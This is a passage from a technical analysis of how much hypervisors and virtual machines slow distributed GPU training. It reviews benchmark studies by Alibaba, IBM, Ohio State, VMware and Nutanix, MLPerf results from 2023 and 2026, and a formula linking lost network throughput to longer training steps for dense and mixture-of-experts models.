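Alibaba's guests are "secure containers". Each is a small VM with its own Linux kernel running on a hypervisor, whereas an ordinary container shares its host's kernel. Lu and colleagues measured overhead by comparing secure containers with ordinary ones, which run without a hypervisor and serve as the bare-metal baseline.

The test connected two servers, each with eight GPUs and four 400 Gb/s adapters. It used perftest, a benchmark that times RDMA transfers between one sender and one receiver, with messages from 2 bytes to 8 MB. The test processes and the guest's virtual processors ran on fixed processor cores to keep the comparison fair. Latency and throughput were almost identical with and without the hypervisor.

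Transfers between GPUs also showed no discernible loss against bare metal. With GPUDirect RDMA, the secure containers reached 393 Gb/s, about 98 per cent of the link speed. The team also tested the approach of HyV and MasQ, two earlier designs that separate control and data in a similar way but were not built for GPU traffic. Their data went through the root complex, and throughput reached only 141 Gb/s. Separating control from data is therefore not enough without the direct path across the PCIe switch.

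Most clouds don't have Stellar, so Alibaba's result for conventional hardware may matter more to other developers. Lu and colleagues combined a virtual function with VxLAN on a ConnectX-7, the NVIDIA adapter common in H100 servers. VxLAN wraps each packet in another packet so that a provider can keep customers' traffic separate on a shared network. The combination increased the latency of an 8-byte message by 7 per cent and reduced bandwidth at 8 MB by 9 per cent.

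It is unclear how much of this loss is due to the VM. VxLAN adds about 50 bytes to every packet, which is about 1 per cent of a 4 KB packet and 5 per cent of a 1 KB packet. The adapter also has to do extra work to wrap and unwrap the data. A provider that gives one customer a separate network for training could do without VxLAN and might avoid much of the loss. The paper gives only two loss percentages for this set-up and none for the sizes in between. Alibaba was also presenting the ConnectX-7 as the inferior alternative to its own product.

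If the figures did apply to a ring, the bandwidth loss would matter more than the added latency. A large all-reduce limited by its adapters would take about 10 per cent longer. An 8-byte RDMA message normally arrives within a few microseconds, so 7 per cent more latency would add perhaps 0.3 microseconds at most. By the ring formula, that would lengthen a 64 MB all-reduce on 1,024 GPUs by less than 4 per cent.

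But point-to-point tests leave out much of what makes an all-reduce difficult. In a ring, a delay at one GPU holds up all the others, and every adapter in a server sends and receives at once. A single sender and receiver with the network to themselves don't have these problems. The Stellar paper does include all-reduces on 512 GPUs, but Lu and colleagues used them to compare ways of spreading packets over the network, not VMs with bare metal.

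Their training test partly fills this gap. On 256 GPUs, they trained four GPT-style models with 7 to 175 billion parameters and one mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Half of the GPUs were in one section of the network and half in another, and they assigned work to the GPUs in random order to create heavy traffic between servers. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model with data parallelism alone, so all 256 GPUs had to combine their gradients. They divided the work for the 175-billion-parameter model in three different ways, with only four GPUs holding each part of the model.

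Training times with and without the hypervisor were nearly identical for all five. Both set-ups used Stellar's adapters and its method of spreading packets, so the hypervisor was the main difference between them. This is the largest controlled comparison of its kind, with eight times as many GPUs as IBM's. But like IBM's all-reduce results, it appears only as a chart. The axis runs to 20 seconds per step, so a difference of 1 or 2 per cent would be hard to see.

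The claim that Stellar speeds up training by as much as 14 per cent comes from a different experiment, in which Lu and colleagues compared Stellar's network transport with that of the ConnectX-7 on 1,024 GPUs. Neither side used a hypervisor, so the result does not measure the cost of a VM.

### Results on InfiniBand

IBM and Alibaba ran their tests over Ethernet. Azure's large training VMs use InfiniBand, and the detailed public comparisons for InfiniBand are much older, mostly from before GPU clusters of this kind existed.

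In *SR-IOV Support for Virtualization on InfiniBand Clusters* (2013), Jose, Li and colleagues at Ohio State University tested an early version of SR-IOV on four servers with 56 Gb/s InfiniBand and no GPUs. They used MPI, the standard communication library for supercomputers. The VMs matched bare metal in peak bandwidth, at 6,283 MB/s, but a one-byte message took 1.39 microseconds, 36 per cent longer than the 1.02 microseconds on bare metal.

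The researchers traced most of the delay to a feature that the virtual function lacked. The physical adapter accepted messages of up to 400 bytes inside the work request, which avoids a separate read from memory. When the researchers turned this feature off on bare metal, the difference nearly disappeared. The driver was an alpha release, so the 36 per cent reflects unfinished software more than any overhead inherent in SR-IOV.

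The VM added more latency when a program waited for an interrupt than when it polled for incoming data. With polling, a one-byte message took 0.83 microseconds on bare metal and 1.53 in the VM. With interrupts, the times rose to 6.19 and 28.43 microseconds. NCCL avoids the added interrupt delay by polling.

Jose and colleagues also concluded that collectives were clearly slower in VMs, but their numbers are hard to interpret. With 32 processes and 8 KB messages, a broadcast took 22.20 microseconds in the best VM set-up and 8.67 on bare metal. An all-to-all exchange, where every process sends different data to every other, took 556 and 406 microseconds. Processes on the same server could exchange data through shared memory in the bare-metal runs but not in the VM runs, so the hypervisor did not cause all of the gap. The paper's all-reduce times are 22.20 microseconds in the VM and 28.20 on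 bare metal. The VM figure is probably a misprint, because it is identical to the broadcast figure and would make the VM faster, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

Lockwood (2013), in *High-Performance Virtualization*, found about 10 per cent more latency and almost no loss of bandwidth with SR-IOV on InfiniBand, but a weather simulation on six servers took about 15 per cent longer. That is more than either network loss, so some of the slowdown probably came from elsewhere, such as the processor and memory. Lockwood considered 15 per cent acceptable for users who wanted to bring their own software environment to a supercomputer, but a company that trains models for months might not accept it.

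A few years later, VMware's *Scaling HPC and ML with GPUDirect RDMA on vSphere 6.7* (2018) added GPUs to the comparison, using two connected servers, each with one P100 GPU and one 56 Gb/s adapter. Both on bare metal and in VMs, GPUDirect RDMA cut the latency of small messages from about 15 microseconds to about 5, over InfiniBand and RoCE, and roughly tripled bandwidth. VMware called the overhead of virtualisation negligible. However, its VMs had the whole adapter rather than a virtual function, and it plotted the bare-metal and VM results in separate charts, so small differences are hard to see.

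For H100 or newer GPUs on InfiniBand, the only public comparison appears to be a 2026 blog post by Nutanix, which sells a hypervisor. Its engineers used NVIDIA servers with eight B200 GPUs and eight ConnectX-7 adapters in InfiniBand mode. They ran NCCL's all-reduce test inside one VM, where the GPUs communicate over NVLink, and across several VMs with eight GPUs each. Both setups achieved more than 99 per cent of bare-metal bandwidth at every message size tested.

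This is the right measurement on recent hardware, and the result is better than IBM's. But Nutanix gives only percentages, without the number of servers, the message sizes or the throughput in GB/s, so readers can't check whether the bare-metal baseline was close to the speed of the links. The claim for "all message sizes" would be stronger if the range included small messages, where delay dominates. If Nutanix tested only two servers, the result would also be a poor guide to delay in a ring of hundreds.

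Two other recent sources are relevant, but neither compares training on the same hardware with and without VMs. VMware's *Deploy Distributed LLM Inference with GPUDirect RDMA over InfiniBand* describes VMs on two H100 servers and promises performance near that of bare metal, but its performance chapter covers running trained models, not training them. NVIDIA compared training in VMs on its GB200 systems with training on a bare-metal reference cluster. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, ran within 3 per cent of the reference. A mixture-of-experts model's iterations took 12 to 14 per cent longer until engineers changed a setting in the virtualisation software. Because the VMs and the reference ran on different machines, the 3 per cent could include differences unrelated to virtualisation.

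The table lists the controlled results. None of the sources gives reliable measurements in GB/s for the same GPU all-reduce on bare metal and in a VM, so the all-reduce loss figures come from a heat map and one vendor's percentages.

| Source | Hardware | Network | Scale | Measure | Loss in the VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohan and colleagues | A100 | RoCE, 8 × 100 Gb/s per server | 4 servers, 32 GPUs | All-reduce with GPUDirect RDMA | Small in a tuned VM; no figure given |
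| Mohan and colleagues | A100 | None | 1 server, 8 GPUs | GPU programs and training | Up to about 5% |
| Mohan and colleagues | A100 | TCP and RoCE, up to 8 × 100 Gb/s per server | 4 servers, 32 GPUs | Training speed, two models | Up to about 5% |
| Mohan and colleagues | A100 servers | TCP over Ethernet | Point to point | Throughput | At most about 2%, measured against the hardware limit |
| Seelam and colleagues | A100 | Ethernet, 800 Gb/s per server | 2 servers, 16 GPUs | Training speed | Generally under 5% |
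| Lu and colleagues | Alibaba's own adapter | RDMA over Ethernet, 400 Gb/s per adapter | 2 servers, point to point | Latency and throughput, including GPUDirect RDMA | None discernible |
| Lu and colleagues | ConnectX-7, virtual function with VxLAN | RDMA over Ethernet | Point to point | Latency at 8 bytes; bandwidth at 8 MB | 7% more latency; 9% less bandwidth |
| Lu and colleagues | Alibaba's own adapter | RDMA over Ethernet | 256 GPUs | Training time, five models | Nearly none; no figure given |
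| Nutanix | B200, ConnectX-7 | InfiniBand | Several VMs with 8 GPUs each | All-reduce bandwidth | Under 1% |
| VMware | P100 | InfiniBand, 56 Gb/s; RoCE, 40 Gb/s | 2 servers, 2 GPUs | Latency and bandwidth between GPUs | Negligible; no figure given |
| Jose and colleagues | No GPUs | InfiniBand, 56 Gb/s | 4 servers; point-to-point test | Latency at 1 byte; peak bandwidth | 36% more latency; no loss of bandwidth |
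| Lockwood | No GPUs | InfiniBand | 6 servers, 96 cores | Run time of a weather simulation | About 15% |

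## What do the largest public training runs in virtual machines show?

The controlled tests used at most 256 GPUs, while the largest training jobs use hundreds of times as many. The main public evidence on larger VM clusters comes from MLPerf Training, a benchmark in which companies measure how long their own machines take to train set models. The most widely cited estimate, that VMs slow training by about 2 per cent, comes from two 2023 results, each on 10,752 GPUs.

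### How MLPerf scores a run

MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the benchmark, defines a score on its *MLPerf Training* results page as the wall-clock time a system needs to train a model to a target quality. In the Closed division, which is meant for comparing systems, everyone has to train the same model. Submitters may still rewrite the software and adjust some training settings. For GPT-OSS 20B, a small mixture-of-experts model added to the suite in 2026, MLCommons (2026) lets them tune the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises.

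Such settings can affect training time more than the machine does. In the Open division, where the rules are looser, the server maker HPE cut the training time of Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack from 475 minutes to 50 by shortening the warm-up and reducing the batch size.

Chance also affects the score, because a model may reach the target a few steps sooner in one run than in the next. Submitters therefore repeat each test, drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. Even then, MLCommons puts the remaining spread at very roughly ±5 per cent, or ±2.5 per cent for imaging tests. Dell, which submits results, lists a minimum of 40 runs for medical imaging but only three for the large language model. With only three runs, the score is based on the single run left after the fastest and slowest are dropped.

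### The 2023 result

In November 2023, NVIDIA and Microsoft both submitted results for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to version 3.1 of MLPerf Training. Each used 10,752 H100 GPUs and NVIDIA's Quantum-2 InfiniBand. MLCommons (2023) called this the largest system ever submitted to the benchmark. NVIDIA's cluster ran on bare metal, and Microsoft's consisted of 1,344 Azure ND H100 v5 VMs.

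NVIDIA quotes times of 3.92 minutes for its own cluster (entry 3.1-2007) and 4.01 minutes for Azure (entry 3.1-2002), both from MLCommons' published results. The difference is about five seconds, or 2.3 per cent. Microsoft rounds it to 2 per cent and presents it under the heading "The power of virtualization".

This is good evidence that VMs don't slow training much. The two clusters had the same number of the same GPUs and the same kind of network, and they trained the same model. NVIDIA also worked closely with Microsoft on the Azure entry, a joint submission, so some of the same experts presumably tuned both. If VMs made training 20 or 30 per cent slower, Azure's cluster would have needed other advantages over NVIDIA's of about that size, which is hard to believe.

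It is much weaker evidence that the penalty is 2 per cent. NVIDIA describes the clusters as "two entirely different, giant-scale systems", so they probably differed in more than the hypervisor. NVIDIA's software improvements alone made its 512-GPU and 768-GPU runs about 10 per cent faster between June and November 2023. NVIDIA later reported a 27 per cent gain over a year at 512 GPUs, on the same type of GPU.

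Microsoft also reported in its announcement that, in a benchmark of running a finished model, GPT-J, its H100 VMs reached 0.99 to 1.05 times the speed of bare-metal servers from other submissions. A hypervisor doesn't in itself make a GPU 5 per cent faster, so the servers must have differed in some other way, and the effect was larger than the 2 per cent that Microsoft attributes to virtualisation in the training test.

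The difference could also be chance. A spread of ±5 per cent on a run of 3.92 minutes is about ±12 seconds, more than twice the difference between the two entries. If both scores vary that much and independently, the uncertainty in their difference is about 7 percentage points, so the results would be compatible with Azure being anywhere from 5 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. MLCommons' ±5 per cent is a rough figure for all non-imaging tests, and GPT-3 may vary less because the test starts from a partly trained model. But the rules required only three runs, so averaging may not have reduced the variation much.

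### What a four-minute benchmark leaves out

Salvator says in *Acing the Test* that the GPT-3 test processes one billion tokens, the fragments of text on which a language model trains. NVIDIA estimates that the same cluster would need eight days for full training on 3.7 trillion tokens. If the 2.3 per cent difference held for the whole run, it would add a little over four hours.

Over eight days, though, servers and network links fail, and the job has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. A four-minute run provides little evidence of how often that happens in VMs or how long recovery takes. Starting a replacement VM can be slow, because pinning the memory of a large VM may take longer than this benchmark.

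The five seconds also aren't enough to tell how much network throughput the VMs lost, because neither company's announcement gives its cluster's all-reduce throughput or the share of communication that overlapped with computation.

MLPerf code may also understate the overhead that VMs would add to ordinary research code. Part of a hypervisor's overhead falls on the processor, and companies that compete in MLPerf work hard to stop the GPUs from waiting for the processor. For the image-generation test in 2023, NVIDIA removed several points at which the processor and GPU had to synchronise, which made training 11 per cent faster. By 2026, NVIDIA could record a whole training step of a mixture-of-experts model as a CUDA graph, a fixed sequence of GPU operations that runs without further instructions from the processor. Processor delays are then unlikely to hold up the GPUs. The draft SL5 standard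 would confine experiments in VMs, and an experimental training script that launches each operation separately is more exposed to these delays.

### Nebius in 2026

MLCommons has since replaced the GPT-3 test with Llama 3.1 405B, a newer and larger model (MLCommons, 2025). The latest round, version 6.0, came out in June 2026, and one of the participating cloud providers states that it used VMs.

Nebius' *MLPerf® Training 6.0* reports results from "virtual instances" on two recent types of NVIDIA system. One is the HGX B300, a conventional server with eight GPUs. On a single HGX B300, Nebius trained Llama 3.1 8B in 72.01 minutes, the fastest of 11 entries with this hardware, and GPT-OSS 20B in 83.62 minutes, the fastest of 12.

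Server makers also submitted B300 results, probably from their own machines running on bare metal, although their statements don't specify this. ASUSTeK, one of them, reported 73.48 minutes for Llama 3.1 8B on an eight-GPU server, 2 per cent longer than Nebius needed in a VM. Nebius was probably faster because it tuned its system better or had luckier runs, not because it used a VM. Its advantage would have outweighed any slowdown from the hypervisor.

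A single server tests only the processor and memory side of virtualisation, because its eight GPUs exchange data over NVLink.

Nebius' other system was the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs in 18 small servers. Nebius wasn't the fastest here, but it came close:

| Test | GPUs | Nebius, in VMs | Fastest entry on the same hardware | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 11.87 min | 11.59 min | 2.4% |
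| FLUX.1 (image generation) | 72 | 37.65 min | 36.54 min | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72 | 18.20 min | 18.05 min | 0.8% |
| FLUX.1 (image generation) | 32 | 65.85 min | 65.03 min | 1.3% |

The Llama comparison is the most useful because the fastest entry, from another cloud provider, Lambda, is known to be bare metal. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, a collection of statements by the submitters, Lambda describes its 72-GPU cluster as bare metal and gives the same time of 11.59 minutes. Nebius was 17 seconds, or 2.4 per cent, slower, which is almost the same percentage difference as in 2023.

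That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because results from two companies with identical GPUs can easily differ by a few per cent for other reasons. AMD, for example, says in the same collection that its partners' results on two language models were within 6 per cent of its own. For the other three rows, Nebius doesn't name the company with the fastest time, so those entries may have run in VMs too.

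The 72-GPU results also test the RDMA network much less than their use of 18 servers suggests. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* explains that NVLink switches connect all 72 GPUs in such a rack, so that they can act "as one giant GPU". A training job that fits in one rack can therefore send its gradients over NVLink and hardly use RDMA.

Nebius' runs on several HGX B300 servers are more relevant, because data has to cross the network between servers. With eight servers, Nebius trained GPT-OSS 20B in 23.48 minutes, 3.56 times as fast as with one. There seems to be no bare-metal comparison of the same two set-ups, but two other cloud providers' times on the older B200 allow a rough check. Lambda needed 96.46 minutes with one B200 server, and CoreWeave needed 26.98 minutes with eight on InfiniBand, 3.58 times as fast.

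If VMs had badly slowed Nebius' network, its gain from adding servers should have been clearly smaller. This check is crude because it combines results from two companies that tuned their systems separately, and CoreWeave didn't specify in its statement whether it used VMs. The check would probably miss a loss of a few per cent. Still, it is almost the only evidence in the 2026 round on how VMs affect training across a network.

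Comparing all the VM entries with all the bare-metal entries would be a better method, but the submitters' statements don't give enough information to sort them. ScitiX, another cloud provider, describes its platform as "close to bare-metal configurations", which suggests some kind of virtualisation without naming it. Oracle used bare-metal servers in an earlier round, version 4.1, but doesn't say in its version 6.0 statement whether it used them again. Google doesn't say which it used either, and the space for Azure's statement is blank.

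### Azure's run on 8,192 GPUs

The blank matters because Azure had one of the largest entries in the 2026 round. It trained Llama 3.1 405B in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200 GPUs, the fastest time for that model. It is unclear whether Azure used VMs, so the run may not be a newer and harder version of the 2023 test, even though it looks like one.

The most detailed account is a post on Microsoft's Azure blog by azinheidarshenas (2026), *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark*. It describes the machines as 2,048 "compute tray nodes" in 128 racks and mentions neither VMs nor bare metal. NVIDIA also reports the result without specifying which was used.

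Azure rents out GB200 GPUs in VMs. In instructions for a different benchmark, Gitau, a Microsoft engineer, tells readers to create an ND GB200 v6 VM. Such a VM has four GPUs, as did each node in the record run. But the physical server also has four, so the node size doesn't show whether the run used VMs. Microsoft gave virtualisation its own heading in 2023, and leaving it out in 2026 might hint at bare metal. That is a weak inference from a short blog post, so the run shouldn't count as evidence about VMs either way unless Microsoft clarifies which it used.

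Azure also used a different network protocol, Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), which runs over Ethernet instead of InfiniBand. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes MRC as an extension of RoCE that Microsoft and OpenAI use in their largest training clusters. An ordinary RoCE connection sends its packets along a single path, so two large transfers can end up on the same link and slow each other down. MRC spreads each connection's packets over many paths, typically 128 to 256, and stops using a path that loses packets. Packets may then arrive out of order, so each one carries its own destination address and key, which let the receiving adapter write it to memory immediately.

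All of this happens in the network adapter, so in principle a VM with direct access to the adapter could use MRC much as it would use RoCE. OpenAI lists Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, the infrastructure behind the record run, among the systems with MRC. The 2023 comparison and Nutanix's all-reduce test both used InfiniBand, so they don't directly cover the network in Microsoft's newest training clusters.

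Even if Azure's nodes were VMs, the run would be a poor test of how much VMs slow training. No other company appears to have trained this model on 8,192 GPUs, so there is no run of the same size to compare it with. NVIDIA used 5,120 GB200s, and CoreWeave used 4,096 of the newer GB300s and took 9.77 minutes. Azure's engineers also made the job depend little on the network between racks by keeping the most urgent exchanges on NVLink and running the gradient exchange between racks alongside computation. azinheidarshenas reports that the GPUs spent only about 20 milliseconds of each training step, which lasted about 1.27 seconds, waiting for that network. If a hypervisor had doubled the wait, each step would have taken 1.6 per cent longer, well within MLPerf's usual spread.

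The post shows that companies could make a better comparison by using step times. Azure's step times varied by only about 0.05 per cent, whereas MLPerf scores vary by around 5 per cent. Much of the spread in the scores comes from the number of steps a model needs to reach its target, which has nothing to do with virtualisation. At 1.27 seconds per step, Azure's whole run can have had at most about 330 steps, so eight more would have lengthened it by 2.4 per cent. If NVIDIA and Microsoft had published step times in 2023, readers could have told whether the 2 per cent difference was due to chance. They still couldn't have separated the hypervisor's effect from the effects of other differences between the clusters.

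### Vela beyond a thousand GPUs

IBM ran all its large jobs on Vela in VMs. Mohan and colleagues published results for up to 1,752 GPUs, some of which may at first suggest that VMs add a large overhead. On 1,024 GPUs in 128 VMs, for example, the fastest all-reduce reached only about 70 per cent of the theoretical hardware limit.

The network switches may account for much of the missing 30 per cent. IBM first installed three servers per rack and later doubled this to six without adding network capacity. Six servers can send 2.4 Tb/s, at 400 Gb/s each, but the links out of the rack carry only 1.6 Tb/s, so the network is oversubscribed. If all six servers sent all their traffic to other racks at once, each would get 67 per cent of its full speed.

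An all-reduce can do better than that if the servers in its ring are ordered to keep some of the traffic inside the rack. The gain also depends on how evenly the traffic spreads over the links, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects. A bare-metal cluster with the same switches would have the same bottleneck.

Mohan and colleagues also trained Granite-50B, an IBM language model with 50 billion parameters. Training speed grew almost in proportion to the number of GPUs up to about 256. Near 1,500 GPUs, it reached about 80 per cent of the ideal throughput. The GPUs used about 45 per cent of their peak arithmetic capacity for the model's own calculations, a measure called model FLOPs utilisation. In High-Performance Linpack, a standard supercomputer benchmark that solves a large system of equations, each GPU ran at about 80 per cent of its single-VM speed on 512 GPUs and about 70 per cent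 near 1,500.

The Linpack percentages compare a large group of VMs with a single VM, so they don't measure any slowdown that the hypervisor causes equally on every server. If the hypervisor slowed every server by 5 per cent, the single VM and each VM in the large group would be 5 per cent slower than bare metal, and the ratio between them would still be 70 per cent. The ratio could also be 70 per cent because of the network, even if the hypervisor caused no slowdown.

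An overhead that grows with the number of servers, such as an extra delay at each hop of a ring, wouldn't cancel out, but IBM published no bare-metal run at that scale to compare against.

Clusters without VMs also lose efficiency as they grow. NVIDIA's bare-metal record for training GPT-3 fell from 10.9 minutes on 3,584 GPUs in June 2023 to 3.92 minutes on 10,752 in November. Training was 2.8 times as fast on three times as many GPUs, an efficiency of 93 per cent, but some of the speedup came from better software. Other companies report lower efficiency, though they don't say whether they used VMs. Cisco, which tested its own servers and switches in the 2026 round, reported 76 to 80 per cent efficiency when it doubled the number of GPUs. CoreWeave trained the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3 in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs and 2.02 minutes on 8,192, so training was 2.7 times as fast on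 four times as many GPUs.

These MLPerf tests aren't directly comparable with Vela's because they train the same model to the same target regardless of the number of GPUs, so each GPU has less to do as the cluster grows. But they show that a loss of 20 or 30 per cent at scale isn't unusual and need not be caused by a hypervisor.

Vela's results can still set a rough upper limit on how much VMs slow training. In IBM's comparison on four servers, training in VMs ran within about 5 per cent of bare-metal speed. If Granite-50B's training lost a similar share of its speed at small scale and then fell to 80 per cent of ideal scaling near 1,500 GPUs, it would run at 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 per cent, of the speed of a perfectly scaling bare-metal cluster. VMs would therefore account for a loss of at most 24 per cent, and they would cause all of it only if a bare-metal cluster lost nothing to its oversubscribed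 network or to delays between servers. The true figure is probably far lower, but to measure it IBM would have to repeat the run without a hypervisor on nearly 190 servers.

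## How does lost throughput turn into longer training?

All-reduce tests show how much network throughput a VM loses, while MLPerf and Vela's large jobs show how long training takes. Converting lost throughput into added training time also requires knowing the share of each training step that the GPUs spend waiting for the network.

### From throughput to step time

Communication makes a training step longer only when the GPUs have to stop computing and wait for data. This waiting time is called exposed communication, and it excludes any communication that runs alongside computation.

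Let *f* be the exposed communication as a share of the bare-metal step, and *b* the fraction by which the VM lowers throughput. At the lower throughput, every transfer takes 1/(1 − *b*) times as long. The exposed part therefore grows from *f* to *f*/(1 − *b*), and the step lengthens by

*f*/(1 − *b*) − *f* = *f* × *b*/(1 − *b*)

Suppose a training step takes 1,000 milliseconds, of which 200 are exposed communication. Lu and colleagues measured a 9 per cent loss of throughput for a conventional virtual function with VxLAN. That loss would lengthen the communication to about 220 milliseconds and the whole step to about 1,020, an increase of 2 per cent.

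Rearranging the formula gives the throughput loss, *b* = *s*/(*f* + *s*), when a run takes a fraction *s* longer and slower communication is the only cause.

| Exposed share of the step | Longer step from a 9% throughput loss | Throughput loss that fits a 2% longer run | Throughput loss that fits a 5% longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 17% | 33% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 9% | 20% |
| 32% | 3.2% | 6% | 14% |

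Azure's and NVIDIA's runs in 2023 differed by only 2 per cent, but the VMs could have lost 17 per cent of their network throughput if the job spent a tenth of its time waiting for the network. Chance widens the range of possible losses further. MLPerf's usual spread would allow Azure to have been 9 per cent slower, and if the job spent 20 per cent of its time waiting, the loss would then be 31 per cent. IBM's limit of about 5 per cent on added training time also allows a much larger loss of throughput.

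The network losses may also be much smaller than the table suggests, because part of a slowdown can come from the processor and memory, as in IBM's 4.8 per cent loss on a single server. If a similar overhead explains Azure's 2 per cent loss, the network may have caused none of it.

### When hidden communication becomes exposed

The formula holds only while the hidden communication takes no longer than the computation it overlaps. Suppose the 1,000-millisecond step consists of 800 milliseconds of computation and 200 of exposed communication, and that another 700 milliseconds of communication run during the computation. After a 9 per cent throughput loss, the hidden part takes 769 milliseconds and still fits. After a 20 per cent loss, it takes 875 milliseconds, 75 more than the computation, and the exposed part grows to 250. The step then takes 1,125 milliseconds, an increase of 12.5 per cent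 instead of the 5 per cent the formula gives.

In this example the slack runs out at a throughput loss of 12.5 per cent. A small loss can therefore add almost nothing to a job's training time, while a slightly larger one can make training much longer.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a condition for hiding communication completely. If *C* is the GPU's peak computing speed and *B* its bandwidth, communication can stay hidden when

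*C*/*B* ≤ computation volume / communication volume

The condition applies to mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the ratio on the right is 6,144 operations per byte, so each GB/s of bandwidth can support about 6.1 trillion operations per second. A 400 Gb/s adapter, which carries 50 GB/s, could support 307 trillion operations per second, or 280 trillion after losing 9 per cent of its bandwidth.

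An H100 can perform almost 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak. But GPUs rarely sustain that rate, and NVLink carries some of the traffic, so a real job could fall on either side of the limit. DeepSeek found that communication took less time than computation in its expert layers and concluded that those layers could tolerate lower bandwidth. But its reported speed-ups are for running models, and training adds a backward pass with its own traffic.

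### How long dense models wait

Lu and colleagues list the communication ratios of four training jobs. Two of the jobs combine data parallelism with tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic within each layer among several GPUs, and pipeline parallelism, which gives different layers to different GPUs.

| Model | GPUs | Tensor-parallel traffic | Data-parallel traffic | Pipeline traffic | Total |
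|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 33 billion parameters | 888 | 4.6% | 21.0% | 2.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT, 200 billion | 1,632 | 10.9% | 1.5% | 20.1% | 32.5% |
| Llama, 2 billion | 16 | None | 17.3% | None | 17.3% |
| Llama, 13 billion | 440 | None | 10.5% | None | 10.5% |

These totals, roughly 10 to 32 per cent, are probably too high to use as values of *f*. Lu and colleagues call them a "communication-to-computation ratio". Taken literally, a ratio of 32 per cent means 32 milliseconds of communication for every 100 of computation, so communication is 24 per cent of the step even if none of it overlaps with computation. A 9 per cent throughput loss would then lengthen the step by 2.4 per cent instead of 3.2.

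The paper also doesn't specify whether the ratios leave out communication hidden behind computation. Alibaba overlaps the two, though Lu and colleagues say the overlap is incomplete in most cases. Data-parallel traffic, which makes up three quarters of the total for the 33-billion-parameter model, is relatively easy to hide. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of training jobs at ByteDance, found that jobs could tolerate delays in data-parallel traffic better than delays in pipeline traffic.

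Tensor-parallel traffic is hard to overlap with computation, but a VM's network adapters usually don't carry it. The tensor-parallel groups in Alibaba's jobs have two or four GPUs, so they fit inside one server and can use NVLink. Excluding this traffic lowers the ratio for the 200-billion-parameter model from 32.5 to 21.6 per cent. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99 per cent of the bytes that GPUs exchanged when training GPT models with 39 to 145 billion parameters. A profile that counts all communication can therefore greatly overstate how much of a step depends on the network.

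Li and colleagues also obtained traces from a company that trained five unnamed models on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication accounted for at most 20, 27, 53, 43 and 55 per cent of the step in the five models. If none of the 55 per cent overlapped with computation and all of it crossed the network, a 9 per cent throughput loss would make the step 5.4 per cent longer.

Azure's record run of 2026 is at the other extreme. Its GPUs spent only about 1.6 per cent of each step waiting for the network between racks. A 9 per cent throughput loss would lengthen such a step by less than 0.2 per cent, provided that the traffic overlapping with computation still caused no waiting.

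### Why mixture-of-experts models wait longer

Developers usually train mixture-of-experts models with expert parallelism, which places different experts on different GPUs. Each expert layer then needs two all-to-all exchanges, one to send the tokens to their experts and one to return the results.

According to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 has 58 expert layers, so it needs 116 exchanges in the forward pass and another 116 in the backward pass. If each exchange moves 200 MB at 50 GB/s, it takes 4 milliseconds, and all 232 take almost a second. A 9 per cent throughput loss would add about 0.09 seconds if none of the communication overlapped with computation.

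Three other papers report similar or higher shares. *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) profiles one of ByteDance's models. *MixNet* (2025) covers two open models, and *DisagMoE* (2026) shows how the share grows with the number of servers.

| Source | What was trained | Communication share |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Internal model on H100-generation GPUs | 32% of training time; 43.6% of the forward pass |
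| *MixNet* | LLaMA-MoE | 42–58% of the step, all-to-all only |
| *MixNet* | Qwen-MoE | Up to 68% of the step, all-to-all only |
| *DisagMoE* | Expert layers on one server, then eight | 22%, rising to nearly 78%, all-to-all only |
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* | DeepSeek-V3 on H100s | 30–40% with a faster all-to-all library; under 5% exposed after overlap |

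The text of *DisagMoE* gives the highest figure, 78 per cent, as a share of total training time, but the chart caption gives it as a share per layer, which would leave out the rest of the step. If it is a share of the whole step, a 9 per cent throughput loss would make the run 7.7 per cent longer.

How much of this traffic reaches the network depends on where the experts are. In NVIDIA's tests on H100s, sending tokens to their experts took 1.3 milliseconds among the eight GPUs of one server and 5.8 milliseconds among 16 GPUs in two servers. On GB200 systems, where NVLink connects up to 72 GPUs, the time rose only from 0.74 milliseconds on eight GPUs to 0.93 on 64. ByteDance avoids slow transfers between experts by keeping each group of experts inside one server and using pipeline parallelism between servers. A VM with a slow network would delay a job arranged this way much less than one that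 spreads its experts over eight H100 servers.

Nebius (2026) provides indirect evidence of how long GPUs wait when the experts are spread out. On 256 B200 GPUs, it replaced the standard all-to-all with DeepEP, a library in which the GPUs start the transfers themselves. Training throughput rose by about 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 65 per cent for a 16-billion-parameter model, which means each step became about 20 and 39 per cent shorter, respectively. The exchanges and the work of preparing them must therefore have taken at least that share of the original step.

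NVIDIA's engineers went further and hid 93 per cent of the communication by running the exchanges for one small batch of data during the computation for another. With exposed communication below 5 per cent of the step, a 9 per cent throughput loss on a VM adds less than 0.5 per cent to the step, provided the computation lasts long enough to hide the slower exchanges. However, NVIDIA notes that the computations next to an exchange are often too short to hide it.

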